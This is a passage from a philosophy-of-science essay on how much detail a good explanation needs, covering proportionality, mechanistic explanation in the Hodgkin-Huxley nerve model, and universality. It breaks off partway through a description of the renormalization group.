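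Removing the pills is harder to justify. If we delete them, the fact that Jones is male still entails that he didn't get pregnant. But if the pills are perfectly reliable, we could instead keep them and delete the fact that he is male, since nobody who takes them gets pregnant. Both deductions are valid, so we also need the deduction to match what happened. Contraceptive pills work mainly by preventing ovulation, and Jones doesn't ovulate, so a deduction that relies on the pills describes steps that never took place.

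For a full example, take a window that Suzy breaks with a rock. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, supposes that she throws it at 3.8 metres per second and that anything above 3 would have been enough. With a few invented details, the starting model could be:

- Suzy, in a green hat, threw a 400-gram rock towards the window at 3.8 metres per second.
- Nothing blocked its path.
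- The pane was ordinary glass, 3 millimetres thick.
- Mars pulled very slightly on the rock.
- A pane like this breaks whenever a rock at least this heavy hits it at more than 3 metres per second.

We can delete the hat and Mars from the explanation because the other statements entail the breakage without them, even though Mars did affect the rock's path by some immeasurable amount. We have to keep the throw and the clear path because the remaining statements don't entail the breakage if we delete either one.

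Next we make the remaining statements more abstract. "Suzy" becomes "someone", "3.8" becomes "more than 3", and "400-gram" becomes "at least 400-gram". Since a thinner pane of the same glass would have broken too, "3 millimetres thick" becomes "at most 3 millimetres thick". The explanation is now that a heavy enough rock flew unobstructed and fast enough at a thin enough pane. The numbers are now thresholds, which show what the breakage depended on.

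The procedure could go further, to "Either someone threw such a rock or a bomb exploded beside the window." This statement is true, more abstract, and with suitable laws entails the breakage, but nobody would call it a better explanation. Strevens blocks this step by requiring cohesion, which means that the different ways of making the model true must form an unbroken range of similar causal processes. A rock at 3.1 metres per second breaks glass in much the same way as a rock at 3.2, and so on for higher speeds, but no such series connects rocks to blast waves.

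This requires a way to measure how similar two causal processes are. A stubborn critic could try to fill the gap with a series of ever smaller bombs that throw stones. According to Bradley, Brad Weslake argues in an unpublished paper that "either this or that" explanations are a problem for Strevens and most of his rivals.

### The peg and the pigeon

Strevens's procedure gives the result that Putnam wanted for the square peg. Start with the position of every molecule. Swapping two of them makes no difference, and neither does carving the peg from oak instead of pine. What remains is that the peg and the board are rigid, that the peg is a square with one-inch sides, and that the hole is one inch across. The diagonal of the square is √2, or about 1.41 inches, so the peg can't go through. (Physicists' minimal models apply a similar idea to whole classes of systems.)

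Putnam said that the molecular derivation was either a terrible explanation or not one at all. Elliott Sober replied, in a passage that Bradley quotes, that the molecular details may interest other people for good reasons, and that an explanation is still an explanation if it tells someone more than he wants to hear. That seems right, but the molecular account could still be a worse explanation than the account in terms of shape.

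In 1992 Stephen Yablo made this idea more exact with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at red cards of any shade and ignore all others. The pigeon sees a scarlet card and pecks. Did it peck because the card was scarlet, or because the card was red?

Yablo's answer was "red", because a cause should be proportional to its effect. The pigeon would still have pecked at a red card that wasn't scarlet, so "scarlet" is more specific than necessary. It would not have pecked at a card of another colour, so "coloured" is not specific enough.

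James Woodward adapted this to his interventionist theory of causation, which says that X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is an idealized experiment that changes X and affects Y only through X. For Woodward, explaining an event means showing what would have happened if things had been different.

In the original version of the theory, the best explanation was the one that answered the most what-if questions. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) adopts the same standard but acknowledges that other accounts of explanatory power may give different results. Because this standard tends to reward detail, Woodward added a proportionality condition. It requires an explanation to give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and only that information, without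 distinguishing between states of the cause that lead to the same effect.

The table shows what someone would predict about other cards from each of three explanations of the pecking, if she took the explanation to mean "this rather than not this".

| Card | What the pigeon does | Scarlet or not | Red or not | Coloured or not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarlet | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks |
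| Crimson | Pecks | Doesn't peck | Pecks | Pecks |
| Cyan | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Pecks |
| Grey | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck | Doesn't peck |

"Scarlet" is too specific and gives the wrong answer for crimson, while "coloured" is too general and gives the wrong answer for cyan. We could correct "scarlet" by listing every shade with the pigeon's response to each. The list would be accurate but would violate the second part of the condition, because it would separate scarlet from crimson when the difference between them doesn't matter.

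As *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* points out, context only fixes the contrast in Woodward's theory. After that, the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on who is talking to whom. "Red" is therefore a better explanation than "scarlet" even if the listener is a painter who wants to know the shade.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, found a gap in Woodward's condition. Suppose we describe the cause with a variable that has just two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan. This information is accurate and contains no distinctions that make no difference to whether the pigeon pecks, so "scarlet rather than cyan" meets the condition as well as "red rather than not red" does.

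The same trick works for almost any event. We can describe the cause exactly as it was, contrast it with one other exact state that would have led to a different outcome, and ignore all other states. For example, we could contrast the peg's actual arrangement of molecules with one particular arrangement that forms a narrow round peg. The condition seemed to favour "red" only because philosophers had contrasted "scarlet" with "not scarlet".

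We can't learn from "scarlet rather than cyan" whether the pigeon would peck at crimson or green. Franklin-Hall suspected that Woodward's supporters were relying on a further, unstated requirement, which she called exhaustivity. The values of the cause variable should cover all the circumstances that could bring about the effect or its absence. By this standard "red" is a better explanation than "scarlet", but it is still not exhaustive, because the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with an electrode. The most exhaustive explanation is that the target was red or at least one of these other things happened.

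This advice would surprise ecologists, who might explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes. To satisfy exhaustivity, they would instead have to say that there was a fox boom, a flood, an outbreak of rabbit influenza, heavy hunting or an earthquake that collapsed the burrows.

Franklin-Hall then tried to rescue the theory by appealing to stability, another merit that Woodward recognizes. A causal relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red cards work only if there is light, and food may work only if air carries its smell. The long list depends on all such conditions together, so it is less stable than "red". Balancing exhaustivity against stability might favor something in the middle.

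But we can write the background conditions into the variable, as in "the card was red and the light was on, or there was food and the air was moving, or..." This variable covers everything and has no background conditions left to fail, so it meets every requirement. Franklin-Hall concluded that the problem is allowing anything with two values to count as a variable. Interventionists could require variables to correspond to natural properties, but Woodward prides himself on avoiding that kind of metaphysics. Or they could follow John Campbell and prefer variables that people can currently control, which would reintroduce human interests.

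### Replies to Franklin-Hall

Blanchard accepts that the condition as written doesn't separate "red rather than not red" from "scarlet rather than cyan", but he denies that interventionists must value every increase in coverage. They want to learn from an explanation which interventions would have changed the outcome.

Let Red be 1 if the card is red and 0 otherwise, and let Peck be 1 if the pigeon pecks and 0 otherwise. Blanchard writes the ordinary explanation as two statements, Red = 1 and Peck = Red. Someone who knows these can work out that a cyan card would have prevented the pecking, so she loses nothing by giving up "scarlet rather than cyan". She can also work out that the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card but not at a green one.

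Let Full be 1 if the card is red or someone feeds or tickles the pigeon, and 0 otherwise. The long explanation is Full = 1 and Peck = Full. A person given only this explanation can work out that the pigeon would not have pecked if nobody had shown it a red card, fed it or tickled it. But she can't work out that changing the card's colour alone would have prevented the peck, because for all she knows someone was tickling the pigeon. Replacing "red" with the long list therefore loses information about interventions.

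Shades exclude one another, whereas the colour of a card has no logical connection with whether anyone tickles the pigeon. Blanchard therefore limits exhaustivity to alternatives of the same kind, such as other colours for the card or other speeds for the rock. This stops the long list from beating "red" but doesn't make "red" the better explanation, so he adds a principle of specificity. Roughly, an explanation is worse if the possible causes it offers include independent factors that we could have changed without changing the outcome. Nobody was tickling the pigeon, so preventing a tickle would not have changed what happened. The same principle counts against "a rock or a bomb", without needing Strevens's measure of similarity.

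These principles rank the pigeon explanations correctly, but the one requiring specificity has a strange consequence. Suppose bridges connect four islands, two of which have an odd number of bridges. Nobody can cross every bridge exactly once and end up where she started. A mathematician would explain this by saying that at least one island has an odd number of bridges. By Blanchard's principle, that is not specific enough, and we should also say which islands have an odd number. He accepts this for questions about one particular set of bridges. The requirement seems too demanding, since the proof works whichever islands they are.

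Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, revised the proportionality condition. Blanchard reports that he also argued for separate variables for colour, tickling and food, which would show that blindfolding the pigeon makes red cards useless but leaves tickling just as effective. Under the revised condition, variables should show more fully how the effect depends on the cause, which counts against "scarlet rather than cyan". The condition no longer rules out distinctions that make no difference to the effect. Lawrence Shapiro and Sober had persuaded Woodward with an example in which Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It would be strange to complain that "Y was 6 because X was 3" is a worse explanation than "Y was 6 because X was either 3 or 22".

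This concession is larger than it looks, because without a rule against distinctions that make no difference to the outcome, Woodward sees no deep reason to prefer "red or not" to a list of every shade and the pigeon's response to it. By the same reasoning, a complete list of molecular arrangements, stating for each whether the peg goes through, would be worse than Putnam's explanation only because nobody could read it.

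Woodward now puts more weight on conditional irrelevance. Once we know the card is red, its shade makes no further difference. *Autonomy generalised* develops the same idea, arguing that small-scale details matter when considered on their own but some become irrelevant once we take the larger-scale facts into account. So we may leave the shade out, but it doesn't follow that mentioning it makes the explanation worse.

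### Bradley on bases and links

Bradley has a different account of why "red" seems better than "scarlet". He divides an explanation into a base, which gives the particular facts, and a link, which is a conditional connecting those facts to the outcome. Removing detail from the "if" part of a conditional makes the conditional more informative.

Suppose there are only three shades of red: scarlet, crimson and maroon. Before we know anything about the pigeon's training, it might peck or not peck at each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. "If the card is scarlet, the pigeon pecks" rules out four of them. "If the card is red, the pigeon pecks" rules out seven. In the base, detail has the opposite effect: "The card is red" leaves three possible shades, but "The card is scarlet" leaves only one. The most informative combination is:

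- Base: the card is scarlet.
- Link: if a card is red, the pigeon pecks at it.

We also need the fact that scarlet is a shade of red. On this view, Yablo was right to want "red" in the link but had no reason to remove "scarlet" from the base.

The distinction works well for the hexed salt. "If hexed salt is put in water, it dissolves" is a weak link because it doesn't cover any other salt. Replacing it with "If salt is put in water, it dissolves" removes the worst fault. The fact that the salt was hexed can stay in the base, where Bradley would have to count it as a small improvement.

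Leaving out detail doesn't always make a link more informative. We could say that morphine put someone to sleep because it has the power to cause sleep, and anything with that power causes sleep. This link mentions no chemistry, but it is uninformative because it is true by definition. Some detailed explanations also fail because they leave too much out. If water boils in a sealed glass until the glass cracks, "Molecule A hit the glass very hard" sounds like a more detailed explanation than "the water was boiling", but it leaves out the other molecules, and A might have been moving unusually fast by chance.

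Bradley applies his theory to contraception too. Sandy is a man, and we want to know why he doesn't get pregnant. Bradley has to call the link "If Sandy is a man or takes birth control pills, he doesn't get pregnant" better than one that mentions only men, because it is more informative. He imagines an alien who knows nothing about human reproduction and reads one chapter about men and another about pills before learning that Sandy is a man. Bradley thinks omitting the chapter on pills would not have improved the explanation.

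Both sides can therefore agree that a link should cover every shade of red, or every square peg with one-inch sides, however its molecules are arranged. They still disagree about the base, particularly whether a list of molecular positions is better than the word "square".

Bradley defends the list by arguing that informative beliefs are better than uninformative ones. Otherwise, he says, the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 would be as good as any belief could be. But a belief can be worth having without improving a particular explanation. Jones's doctor would want to know about the pills, but they have nothing to do with why Jones isn't pregnant. Bradley admits that some other explanatory virtue could favour removing information, but he doubts that there is one.

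### Clarke's four kinds of abstraction

In everyday speech, people rarely say how each fact they mention is linked to the outcome, so an irrelevant detail can mislead. Clarke (2015), in *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail*, imagines that Eve, a lawyer, hallucinated because she took more than 1,000 milligrams of mescaline. A listener who hears that Eve hallucinated "because she took more than 1,000 milligrams of mescaline and is a lawyer" will wrongly infer that her profession mattered, even though both facts about her are true.

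Clarke calls explanations "laconic" when they leave the link unstated. His account explains why "it dissolved because it was hexed salt" sounds so wrong and how to repair it. If the speaker adds that unhexed salt dissolves just as well, mentioning the spell becomes pointless but is no longer misleading.

Giving an over-precise dose is a milder fault. "She took exactly 2,500 milligrams" correctly suggests that this dose was enough and that taking none would not have been, but the listener doesn't learn that the threshold is 1,000 milligrams.

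Philosophers often describe all such cases as abstracting away from detail. Clarke found that they were recommending at least four different things:

| What is more or less abstract | More abstract | Less abstract | Associated with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The individuals a generalization covers | All mammals | All humans | Kitcher, Fodor |
| The states it covers | Every dose | Only 0 to 1 mg and 5,000 to 5,001 mg | Woodward and Hitchcock |
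| The facts cited about the case | More than 1,000 mg | Exactly 2,500 mg | Weslake, possibly Putnam |
| The wording | More than 1,000 mg | More than 10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)² mg | Kincaid |

We can change any one of these without changing the others. The two descriptions in the last row, for example, are mathematically equivalent, so they have the same consequences.

The arguments for the four kinds also differ. A generalization about all mammals can help explain the hallucinations of a monkey called Mojo. That plainly helps anyone studying Mojo, but it is much less clear that covering Mojo helps us understand Eve. Philosophers who think it does usually believe that explaining means unifying many cases under one pattern. A generalization that covers more doses does help us understand Eve, if understanding her case means knowing what would have happened had she taken more or less.

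Simple wording helps because people can't see at a glance what a complicated formula implies. Clarke accepts that a perfect mathematician would gain nothing from the simpler version. Railton and Bradley also attribute the trouble with an enormous explanation to its audience. So someone who prefers Putnam's "square" to the molecular list only because nobody could read the list doesn't disagree with them.

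The term "higher-level" is similarly ambiguous. In *How to define levels of explanation and evaluate their indispensability*, Clarke (2016) argues that the familiar case for higher-level explanations, that they abstract from lower-level details, is a template for several arguments.

In an example from his earlier paper, more than a million people in some society carried herpes in 1990. One epidemiologist explains this by tracing a million chains of infection, such as the one from Vinesh to Alex to Caitlin to Patrick. Another points out that more than 900,000 people had the virus in 1989, and that the society is conservative and condoms are hard to get. She adds that its network of sexual relationships has a certain structure, then uses an equation to derive the total for 1990.

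Her explanation is simpler, and it cites a number where her colleague cites 900,000 names. But her equation doesn't cover a wider range of individuals than his generalization, because hers is about populations and his is about people. It doesn't cover a wider range of the same states either. She can answer some questions that he can't, such as what would have happened in a less conservative society. Clarke points out that this advantage comes from including facts about the society that her colleague left out, rather than from abstraction.

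## When filling in a mechanism makes an explanation better

Like Clarke's second epidemiologist, biologists often explain more by adding facts about how a system works. To explain how a kidney filters blood or how a nerve carries a signal, they identify the parts, find out what each one does, and show how they work together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now accept: a mechanism has parts whose activities and organization are responsible for some phenomenon. A clock is a mechanism because it keeps time only when its parts are put together properly, whereas a pile of sand is only a sum because it weighs the same however we arrange the grains. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts, their activities and their organization.

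Being "responsible for" a phenomenon can mean two things, which Siegel and Craver (2023) illustrate in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* with the kidney's control of blood concentration. An etiological explanation describes what came before, such as how the kidney developed or how natural selection shaped it, while a constitutive explanation describes the kidney's inner workings, such as how its filters and tubules regulate the blood now.

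Whether an explanation needs a mechanism depends on the question. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, pV = nRT, helps to explain the popping, because it relates the temperature of the gas to its pressure and volume, and Anna raised the temperature. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates the fact more precisely. To answer that question, we need to explain that molecules move faster in a hotter gas and push harder on whatever contains them. Siegel and Craver call a model "phenomenal" if it describes what goes into a system and what comes out but nothing in between. Such a model can explain a particular output by its input, but it can't explain why the two are related.

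### The equations for a nerve impulse

The standard test case is a model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. A nerve cell sends signals along a thin fibre, the axon, as brief electrical pulses called action potentials. At rest, the inside of the axon is about 60 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a pulse, the voltage rises above zero and falls back within a few milliseconds.

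Hodgkin and Huxley worked on the giant axon of the squid, which is wide enough to hold a wire. They used a circuit that keeps the voltage fixed at a chosen level, and measured how much current sodium and potassium ions carried across the membrane at each level. Then they fitted equations to the measurements. The main one is:

C × dV/dt = I − gK × n⁴ × (V − EK) − gNa × m³ × h × (V − ENa) − gL × (V − EL)

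Here V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current the experimenter adds. The other three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current, and a small leak current. By Ohm's law, each current is a conductance multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which that current would be zero. The constants gK and gNa are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium. The fraction available at any moment depends on n, m and h, which vary between 0 and 1. Each follows an equation like dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where the rates α and β depend on V.

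In these equations, a pulse starts when a stimulus raises the voltage a little. In response, m rises quickly and sodium flows in. That raises the voltage further, which raises m further. More slowly, h falls and shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops again.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to measurements from axons with the voltage held fixed, then used them to calculate what would happen in an axon whose voltage was free to change. They got the pulse's shape, size and threshold about right, as well as the short period afterwards when the axon is hard to excite. They calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The agreement is impressive because they hadn't fitted the equations to any moving pulse.

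Craver (2007), in *When Mechanistic Models Explain*, points out that the Hodgkin-Huxley model draws on several laws of physics and chemistry and lets us derive many electrical features of neurons in many species. This is just what Hempel wanted from an explanation. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley denied that they had explained the action potential. They warned that equations of a very different form could probably have described the data equally well. They chose the fourth power of n because it fitted the delayed rise of the potassium current, and noted that a fifth or sixth power would have fitted slightly better but wasn't worth the extra complication.

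They did suggest what the powers might mean. Perhaps potassium can cross at some spot in the membrane only when four charged particles have all moved into position. If each particle independently has probability n of being in position, the probability that all four are is n⁴. Similarly, three particles might admit sodium and a fourth might block it. But they had no direct evidence of such particles, and nobody knew what the ions passed through.

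### What the channels added

The answer came over several decades. In 1973 Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla detected the tiny current produced by charges moving inside the membrane before the sodium gates open. Three years later, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels in frog muscle, which switched abruptly on and off. In 1984 Shosaku Numa's group worked out the amino acid sequence of a sodium channel, a large protein with four similar sections, each with a positively charged segment that could respond to voltage.

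In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon's group published the structure of a potassium channel from a bacterium. Four identical subunits surround a pore, and oxygen atoms line its narrowest part. In water, a potassium ion is surrounded by water molecules, which it has to shed to enter the pore. The oxygen atoms are spaced so that they replace the water. A sodium ion is smaller and fits them badly, so it mostly stays out.

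These details let biologists answer questions that Hodgkin and Huxley couldn't. For instance, pufferfish poison stops nerve impulses. In the 1952 model, we can imitate the poison by setting gNa to zero, but we can't say why it has that effect. We now know that the poison molecule plugs the outer mouth of the sodium channel.

In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver defends Hodgkin and Huxley's modest view of their 1952 model and rejects the idea that deriving a phenomenon from physical laws is enough to explain it. Levy (2014), however, thinks the model does explain. In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, he reads it as deliberately leaving out molecular details to show how the behaviour of the whole cell results from many small events.

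The two views fit different questions. The 1952 model explains why the voltage shoots up and then falls back. It includes a membrane that stores charge, two ions moving in opposite directions, and a fast process followed by two slower ones. Together these account for the pulse, so the model isn't a black box on this question. But for why the membrane lets in more sodium when the voltage rises, the model has only a curve fitted to the measurements. The discovery of the channels transformed the answer to this second question but changed the answer to the first much less.

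### Sketches and possible mechanisms

Craver also distinguished a sketch from a complete explanation, according to a summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010). A sketch has gaps, often hidden behind filler terms such as "processing", "encoding" or "activation", which suggest that something happens without specifying what. "The membrane becomes permeable to sodium" was such a filler in 1952.

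The other distinction is between how-possibly models, which describe parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, and how-actually models, which describe the ones that do. Evidence can gradually move a model from the first kind to the second.

People easily confuse these distinctions because scientists often make progress on both at once. But a sketch may be true as far as it goes, and a how-possibly model may be complete down to the last gear and still describe a mechanism that doesn't exist. The history of the ion channels includes both kinds of progress:

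| In 1952 | Later | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something lets potassium through | Potassium passes through a protein pore lined with oxygen atoms | A description replaced a filler term |
| Charged particles might move and open the way | Experimenters measured the moving charge and found charged segments in the protein | Evidence supported a conjecture |
| Sodium is blocked by a particle that moves independently of the others | Part of the protein plugs the pore, mostly after the channel has begun to open | Evidence corrected a conjecture |

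Describing the potassium pore made the explanation longer. Measuring the moving charge taught scientists more about something Hodgkin and Huxley had already described. A scientist who wants to turn a how-possibly model into a how-actually one may therefore need an experiment rather than a longer description. More detail about the independent blocking particle would not have helped, because the particle doesn't move independently.

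### Must mechanists want every detail?

If filling in a mechanism improves an explanation, mechanists may seem committed to welcoming every detail. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, quotes the mechanist David Kaplan's principle "the more detail, the better", but adds that Kaplan doesn't count causally irrelevant detail as explanatory. Critics take the principle literally and object that scientists constantly leave details out and often prefer the shorter model, so a theory that treats every omission as a defect gets scientific practice wrong.

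Craver has denied holding the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports his reply that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave details out. His reply is close to Railton's view of his ideal text, and the encyclopedia questions what to make of an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever realize.

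Craver and Kaplan gave a better reply in 2020. They argued that adding relevant details improves an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast. Suppose we ask why P happened rather than P′. They call an explanation Salmon-complete, after Wesley Salmon, if it contains all the factors relevant to P rather than P′ and nothing else. Of two models, the one that captures more of these factors explains the contrast better, other things being equal. Adding any other detail doesn't improve the explanation.

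To explain why the squid's axon fired rather than staying silent, we need to know that the stimulus pushed the voltage past the threshold. To explain why the pulse travelled at 21 metres per second rather than 15, we need the axon's width and temperature. A model that included every protein in the cell would answer neither question better. Miłkowski similarly points out that we don't mention who manufactured a mousetrap's metal parts when we explain how it works, because it would catch mice just as well if another company had made them.

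This answers the critics' charge as they stated it. It doesn't settle whether an irrelevant detail makes an explanation worse, because Craver and Kaplan's comparison counts only relevant details. A model with a hundred irrelevant details added would no longer be Salmon-complete, but it would capture as many relevant details as before.

Scientists also need a way to tell whether they have found all the relevant factors. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, suggests building a mathematical model of the known mechanism and running it to see whether those factors are enough. Hodgkin and Huxley's calculation of the pulse was such a test. If it had failed badly, they would have had reason to look for another current. But a successful run doesn't prove that the explanation is complete because, as Miłkowski warns, programmers often add pieces without evidence just to make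 a simulation run.

### Problems with the contrast

Some philosophers who accept Craver and Kaplan's strategy have found three problems with treating the phenomenon itself as a contrast, the first of which they call the odd ontology problem. Mechanists usually think of a phenomenon as something that happens, such as an axon firing, and of the mechanism as what makes it up. Sodium channels can be part of a firing axon, but it is much harder to see how they could be part of "firing rather than staying silent", since the axon never stayed silent.

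The second is that mechanisms multiply. Different contrasts have different relevant factors, so a single pulse would have one mechanism for firing rather than not firing, another for travelling at 21 metres per second rather than 15, and so on without end. Physiologists, however, think they are studying one mechanism and asking many questions about it.

The third problem concerns ontic completeness, which is the completeness of the mechanism in the world rather than of a description. Craver often uses "explanation" for the mechanism itself. But the factors that distinguish a fast pulse from a slow one may not form a working mechanism. Both pulses need sodium channels, but if the channels are the same in both cases, they aren't among those factors. The "complete" mechanism for the difference in speed would then lack parts needed to produce any pulse at all. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*,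 blames many disputes in this area on a failure to distinguish mechanisms, the ways we represent them, and mechanistic explanations.

All three problems disappear if we treat the contrast as part of the question rather than part of the phenomenon. One whole mechanism makes the axon fire, and different features of it are relevant to different questions. Craver and Kaplan would have to change very little in their account to adopt this repair.

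They still need a way to find the relevant features. One proposal is to compare the actual mechanism with the one that would have produced the alternative and count the differences. Computer scientists compare words similarly, by counting how many letters they must add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. "Cart" becomes "chart" with one added letter. If the alternative is a slower pulse, we could look among axons that conduct at 15 metres per second for the one most like the actual axon, and cite what differs.

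Several axons may be equally good candidates, however. A narrower axon would conduct more slowly, and so would a colder one, and there is no obvious way to say which is more similar to the original. Strevens had the same difficulty saying which causal processes are alike. In practice the questioner can often settle the matter, for example by pointing to another axon in the same dish that is just as warm but conducts more slowly.

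### How far down to go

Craver and Kaplan must also answer a "vertical" version of the charge, about smaller and smaller parts. Whether an axon fires depends on its sodium channels. Whether a channel opens depends on its atoms, which depend on their quarks. If all of these are relevant to the firing, and more relevant detail is always better, biologists should keep adding detail down to the level of fundamental physics.

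Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, calls this the stop problem, and thinks it is especially awkward for mechanists. They say that a black box doesn't explain and we have to break it into parts. But if breaking the neuron into channels makes the explanation better, breaking the channels into atoms should make it better still. Many mechanists recommend going down just one level, so that channels explain the neuron, the channel's own parts explain the channel, and each explanation stays separate. Franklin-Hall replies that they need to explain what we gain by stopping there, or at least why we lose nothing.

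The contrast in a question helps to show why we often lose nothing by leaving out detail. People with an inherited condition called paramyotonia congenita have muscles that stiffen in the cold. In many of them, a single changed amino acid makes the muscle's sodium channels slow to shut off. To explain why their muscles stay contracted when other people's relax, we have to mention that amino acid. But if we want to explain why a squid axon fired when someone stimulated it, once we know how the axon's conductances respond to voltage, more facts about its atoms make no difference to whether it fires. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. It gives us a principle for when to stop adding detail, and the stopping point depends on the question.

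It meets the weaker of Franklin-Hall's two demands but not the stronger, since it only permits us to leave the atoms out.

Her main argument in the paper is that the standards mechanists have proposed, for causes, parts and levels, don't separate good explanations from bad ones. She compares the textbook account of how a neuron passes on a signal with three bad accounts, all of them true:

- In one, the signal makes the membrane vibrate slightly, and the vibration is reliably followed by the later steps, although it doesn't cause them.
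- In another, the neuron consists of four big chunks, each a quarter of its length, and each chunk changes the state of the next.
- In the last, the neuron is an enormous arrangement of atoms that obey physical laws.

Mechanists want to reject the quarter-neurons because they aren't real working parts. Craver's tests for a real part are whether we can detect it in several independent ways, whether we can use it to affect other things, whether it exists in normal cells, and whether it has a stable set of properties. Quarter-neurons can pass all four. Demanding the most stable properties possible would also exclude proteins, which fall apart when conditions change even moderately, and leave only the entities of basic physics.

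Craver also proposes a more sophisticated test, called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part can change what the whole does, and activating the whole can change what the part does. Sodium channels pass, because poisoning them stops the pulse and stimulating the axon opens them. But a quarter of a neuron passes too, because damaging it changes what the neuron does and stimulating the neuron changes what happens in that quarter. Franklin-Hall adds that mechanists can't say what lies one level down unless they can say what counts as a real part.

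A mechanist could reply that the quarter-neuron account lets us answer very few questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, it doesn't help us predict the effect of pufferfish poison or of removing calcium from the surrounding fluid. That is a good reason to prefer the channel account, but by the same standard a complete atomic model seems better still, since it would let us answer even more questions. So the mechanist has to consider only the questions that matter for the contrast, and then compare how directly each account lets us answer them. Nobody has yet turned this into a precise rule. Siegel and Craver list finding the right level as an open problem, and they think mechanists and interventionists will have to solve it together.

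### Idealization in brain simulations

Most mechanists allow simplified models because scientists have limited time, data and computing power. Miłkowski thinks explanations of sufficiently complex mechanisms would require idealization even without those limits.

Miłkowski discusses two simulations. Blue Brain modelled a patch of the cortex of a 14-day-old rat in unprecedented detail. Spaun, built in Chris Eliasmith's laboratory, had 2.5 million simulated neurons and far less biological detail, but could do eight different tasks. If detail were all that mattered, Blue Brain would be the better explanation. Miłkowski first asks which phenomenon a simulation is supposed to explain, because until the modellers specify one, they can't say which details are relevant or test whether the model is complete.

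Adding detail about a mechanism also can't complete an explanation if the phenomenon is specified incorrectly. In the Wason task, a reasoning puzzle, people have to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, and most choose wrongly. Psychologists proposed many explanations of this typical result. But some researchers think that people interpret the ambiguous instructions differently, and that averaging their answers made several phenomena look like one. If so, more detail could not complete the explanation, because no single mechanism produces the average result.

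Miłkowski gives two arguments for idealization. The first, Bonini's paradox, is that a model as complex as the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain. This is a good reason for people to simplify, but Railton and Bradley would say it concerns only the audience. The second argument is that a complete model should include only what is relevant to its phenomenon. This holds in principle for any audience, but leaving out irrelevant facts isn't idealization in the usual sense, which is deliberately misdescribing something.

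Miłkowski is more convincing on idealized phenomena. Linguists want to explain how people can produce an unlimited number of sentences, although nobody ever has or will. They have good theoretical reasons for describing the ability this way, and a model that includes everything relevant to the idealized ability is complete even though it leaves out tiredness and death. Miłkowski therefore shows that an idealized model can be complete, but not that complexity alone makes idealization necessary.

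Whether an idealization is harmless depends on the case. Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane's conductance as a smooth quantity, but single channels open and close at random. A squid's giant axon has so many channels that the randomness averages out, and adding it to the model would barely change the predicted pulse. In an axon less than about a tenth of a micrometre wide, a few channels that happen to open together can set off a pulse without any stimulus. An explanation of that pulse has to include the random behaviour of single channels, which Hodgkin and Huxley could ignore.

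## Choosing how coarse an explanation should be

Small differences cancel out in many systems besides the squid's giant axon, so things made of quite different parts can behave alike on a larger scale. The philosopher Robert Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, gives the example of rainbows. To explain the exact spacing and brightness of one rainbow, we may need to know the sizes of the drops in that shower. But we can also ask why rainbows look so similar when no two showers have the same drops. Batterman argues that explaining every rainbow separately still wouldn't explain why they look alike.

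### Why different fluids behave alike

His main example is the boiling of fluids. In a sealed container at the right pressure, a liquid and its vapour can exist side by side. As the container gets hotter, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at a critical temperature there is no difference between them. This temperature is about 374°C for water and 31°C for carbon dioxide. Let ε be how far the fluid is below its critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature in kelvin. Just below the critical point,

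density of liquid − density of vapour ∝ ε^β.

The exponent β is about one third, so the difference in density roughly halves when the temperature gets eight times closer to the critical temperature. β is the same for fluids with very different molecules. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted measurements for eight fluids, scaling each by its own critical temperature and density, and they all fell on one curve. When some magnets are heated, their magnetism disappears with the same exponent. Physicists call this agreement universality.

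Suppose someone derived carbon dioxide's exponent from quantum mechanics by following every molecule, then did the same for xenon and got the same number. She still wouldn't know whether the agreement was a coincidence or what to expect from a third fluid. The physicist Michael Fisher, whom Batterman quotes, said that if a large enough computer solved the equations and produced the right answer, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case".

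Physicists explain the agreement with a technique called the renormalization group. It is easiest to follow in the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. For a fluid, an up arrow could stand for a dense patch and a down arrow for a less dense one.

1. Divide the grid into blocks of, say, nine arrows, and replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the nine did.
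2. Shrink the new grid until its arrows are as close together as the old ones were, and work out how strongly they now influence each other.
3. Repeat.

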